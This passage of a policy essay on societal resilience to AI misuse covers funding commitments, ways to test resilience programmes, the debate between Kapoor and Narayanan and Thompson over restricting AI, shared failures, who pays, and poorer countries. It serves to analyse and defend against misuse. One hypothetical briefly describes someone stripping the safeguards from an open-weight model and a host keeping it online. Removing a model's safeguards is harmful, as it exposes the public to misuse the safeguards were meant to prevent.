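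The method measures what a company discloses, so a firm could improve its profile by publishing more documents, and good safeguards that it keeps confidential wouldn't count. Simons and colleagues use Microsoft as an illustration and don't give it a score. As next steps, they suggest checking whether different reviewers reach the same conclusions and whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents.

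### Spending and results so far

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Plans for responding to cyberattacks were fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content were still at an early stage. There was little evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI.

They also listed some of the main funding commitments:

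| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical work on AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research on AI's economic effects |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants for projects that protect social systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Work such as marking AI-generated media and educating the public |

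Without the first row, the total is about $67 million. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone, about 500 times as much. Some of the $67 million also has little to do with misuse.

Total funding for resilience depends largely on how the OpenAI Foundation divides its $25 billion pledge. If a tenth went to resilience, that $2.5 billion would far exceed all the other commitments combined. However, the pledged money may not all be spent, and money for technical work may not reach a hospital that needs more staff.

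The table leaves out later programmes, such as the usage credits Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. It also leaves out most public spending on resilience, because governments don't label the budgets of hospitals, police forces and cybersecurity agencies as AI resilience. A country could therefore be well prepared while spending very little on "AI resilience", or poorly prepared despite spending a lot on it.

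No published evaluation seems to show that any of these programmes has reduced harm from AI misuse. Reported results tend to be counts of activities, such as grants awarded or people trained. The FBI's figures on frozen payments are more useful because they measure money that criminals didn't keep, though they don't show what would have happened without the team.

Better tests needn't be very expensive. Suppose a government plans to pay for backups and recovery training at 60 hospitals. It could choose 30 at random to go first, then ask all 60 to restore their records in an unannounced exercise. If the first group typically took 12 hours and the second took 40, the programme would clearly have sped up recovery. The second group would still get its money a year later. The test wouldn't show whether the programme prevented any attacks.

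Researchers have few attacks to learn from, especially when the worst ones have never happened. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends using today's smaller harms to learn how to manage larger ones.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's dispute with Thompson

Some people doubt that society can prepare quickly enough and want stronger restrictions on AI companies in the meantime. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discusses Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI is a "normal" general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. He largely accepts their argument that its effects on jobs will be slow but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

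Thompson's main reason is that AI models can develop dangerous abilities their developers didn't expect. He writes that he could understand a plan to treat AI as an abnormal technology, which "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against selling products that are too dangerous. He concludes that AI is abnormal but doesn't specify such rules in detail. Kapoor and Narayanan take his conclusion as support for them.

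In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government action extraordinary:

- It responds to harm that officials expect, before there is evidence that the harm will occur.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

They think an action needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 had all three. It responded to a possible danger, it cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and it took effect immediately without a public explanation.

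The same test applies to some resilience measures. A law requiring every supplier to screen DNA orders would restrict companies that have harmed nobody, to prevent an attack that may never come. Kapoor and Narayanan still support better screening, so they seem to object more to broad restrictions with weak oversight than to restrictions as such.

Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, expect that controls on the spread of AI abilities would become increasingly intrusive. Controls on nuclear weapons required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the weapons depend on a scarce material. AI has no equally good bottleneck, so they think governments would move on to licensing models and restricting open-weight releases.

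They also point to past overreactions. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later rolled back the encryption rules, and encryption became essential for online banking and shopping.

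These cases show that governments can restrict too much, but not that every restriction is a mistake. Publishing an encryption program couldn't start a pandemic, which is one of the harms that restrictions on AI are meant to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they see voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time.

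Thompson's point about unexpected abilities supports both sides. If nobody can predict what a model will do, any list of abilities to restrict will be incomplete, which favours general resilience. But a new ability could also cause a catastrophe before anyone has prepared for it, and a measure that removes 10% of the harm would then help little. The choice depends on whether society is likely to be able to recover from the unexpected harm.

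### Weak government

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a serious problem with their proposal. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to work together and thousands of local organisations to act on warnings. They think the US government is bad at this, because it has accumulated so many procedures and so many people who can block a decision. They call its record on resilience underwhelming.

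A restriction can be much simpler to impose, since the government can give orders to a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is part of its appeal. They still prefer to improve ordinary policymaking, because governments will need it for future technologies too, and because a defence that relies only on restrictions could fail as soon as someone finds a cheaper way to train models.

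This is reasonable in the long run, but a government choosing today should compare the measures it can deliver. If a general measure would remove 10% of the harm if every organisation carried it out, but only half do, it might remove only 5%. In the earlier example, that would make it a worse choice than the specific measure.

Incompetence also weakens restrictions. The order against Fable 5, for example, cut off American defenders too. A government with little capacity should probably start with measures that need few people to cooperate, such as paying a large software supplier to send security updates automatically.

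### Failures that several parties share

A disaster could also result from several smaller mistakes by different organisations. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already failed and work backwards to possible causes. The Belfer Center published one in October 2026 on a hypothetical first major terrorist attack to use AI. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

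In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model without testing what it can do after retraining. Someone removes its safeguards, and a model-hosting website keeps the altered version online despite complaints. The complaints also reach a government agency, but nobody there has the job of following them up. The developer, the website and the agency could each have reduced the danger, and each could reasonably claim that another should have acted first.

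The parties can prevent some of this confusion by agreeing in advance on who does what. For example, the developer could test the retrained model, the website could set a deadline for reviewing complaints, and the agency could name an official who has to respond. Exercises that include all three would show whether warnings reach the right person.

Preparing before an attack may also prevent an overreaction afterwards. The article in Breaking Defense warns that a major attack involving AI could lead to unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation, including more surveillance and limits on distributing models. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to impose more burdensome restrictions.

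### Who should pay

Private companies will probably invest too little in resilience, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose an AI company could spend $1 million on a measure that prevents $3 million of harm, only $200,000 of which would have fallen on the company. The measure is worthwhile for society, but the company would lose $800,000 by paying for it.

Governments can change this by offering tax credits, or by promising in advance to buy a product such as a better respirator if someone develops it. They can also make companies liable for harm, or require them to have insurance. Liability works best when investigators can trace the harm to a particular model and show that its developer was careless. That will often be impossible with fraud, because the criminal may have used several models or none.

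A levy on AI developers wouldn't require tracing each harm, so it suits general measures better. For scale, 1% of private investment in generative AI in 2024 was $339 million, about five times the $67 million in smaller commitments. But a levy would also fall on careful companies and raise little from developers who give their models away. It could increase prices for users who pose no risk.

Without such rules, developers could shift costs to the public. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience has the advantage of imposing no costs on AI companies. Someone else then has to pay, such as taxpayers or the customers of a bank that needs better fraud detection. Simons and colleagues note the objection that talk of resilience can make AI's spread seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. They found that Microsoft's guidance passed some responsibility for using agents safely to its customers.

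Developers shouldn't have to pay for everything, though. Hospitals without backups were vulnerable to ransomware long before language models existed, and better ventilation would also reduce ordinary flu. A fair rule might charge developers for the harm their models add, and leave the rest to governments and the organisations that benefit. But uplift is so hard to measure that any exact division would be partly arbitrary.

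### Poorer countries

Poorer countries may get fewer of AI's benefits and still face much of the danger. In early 2026, more than half the people in some countries used AI, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who have never used AI can still be defrauded by criminals who use it, or catch a virus engineered with its help.

These countries also have less money for spare hospital beds and cybersecurity staff, which is why SCAF treats low incomes and weak public services as forms of vulnerability. Their vulnerability may also be harder to assess, since Gandhi and colleagues had trouble finding current data even for Australia.

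Restrictions could widen the gap between countries' defences. When only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, defenders elsewhere had weaker tools. Open-weight models are a cheap alternative that a hospital or bank can adapt to a local language, so banning them might harm poorer countries more than rich ones. But criminals who target hospitals and banks can use the same models, and a small bank may have nobody with the skill to use them for defence.

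Rich countries protect their own citizens when they pay for disease surveillance abroad, because an outbreak anywhere can reach them within days. They have less direct interest in stopping fraud against people in other countries, so anti-fraud programmes may have to rely more on aid. The cost of extending help also varies. Once a supplier has fixed its software, it can send the update to every country at almost no extra cost, but nurses and network technicians have to be trained and paid in each one.
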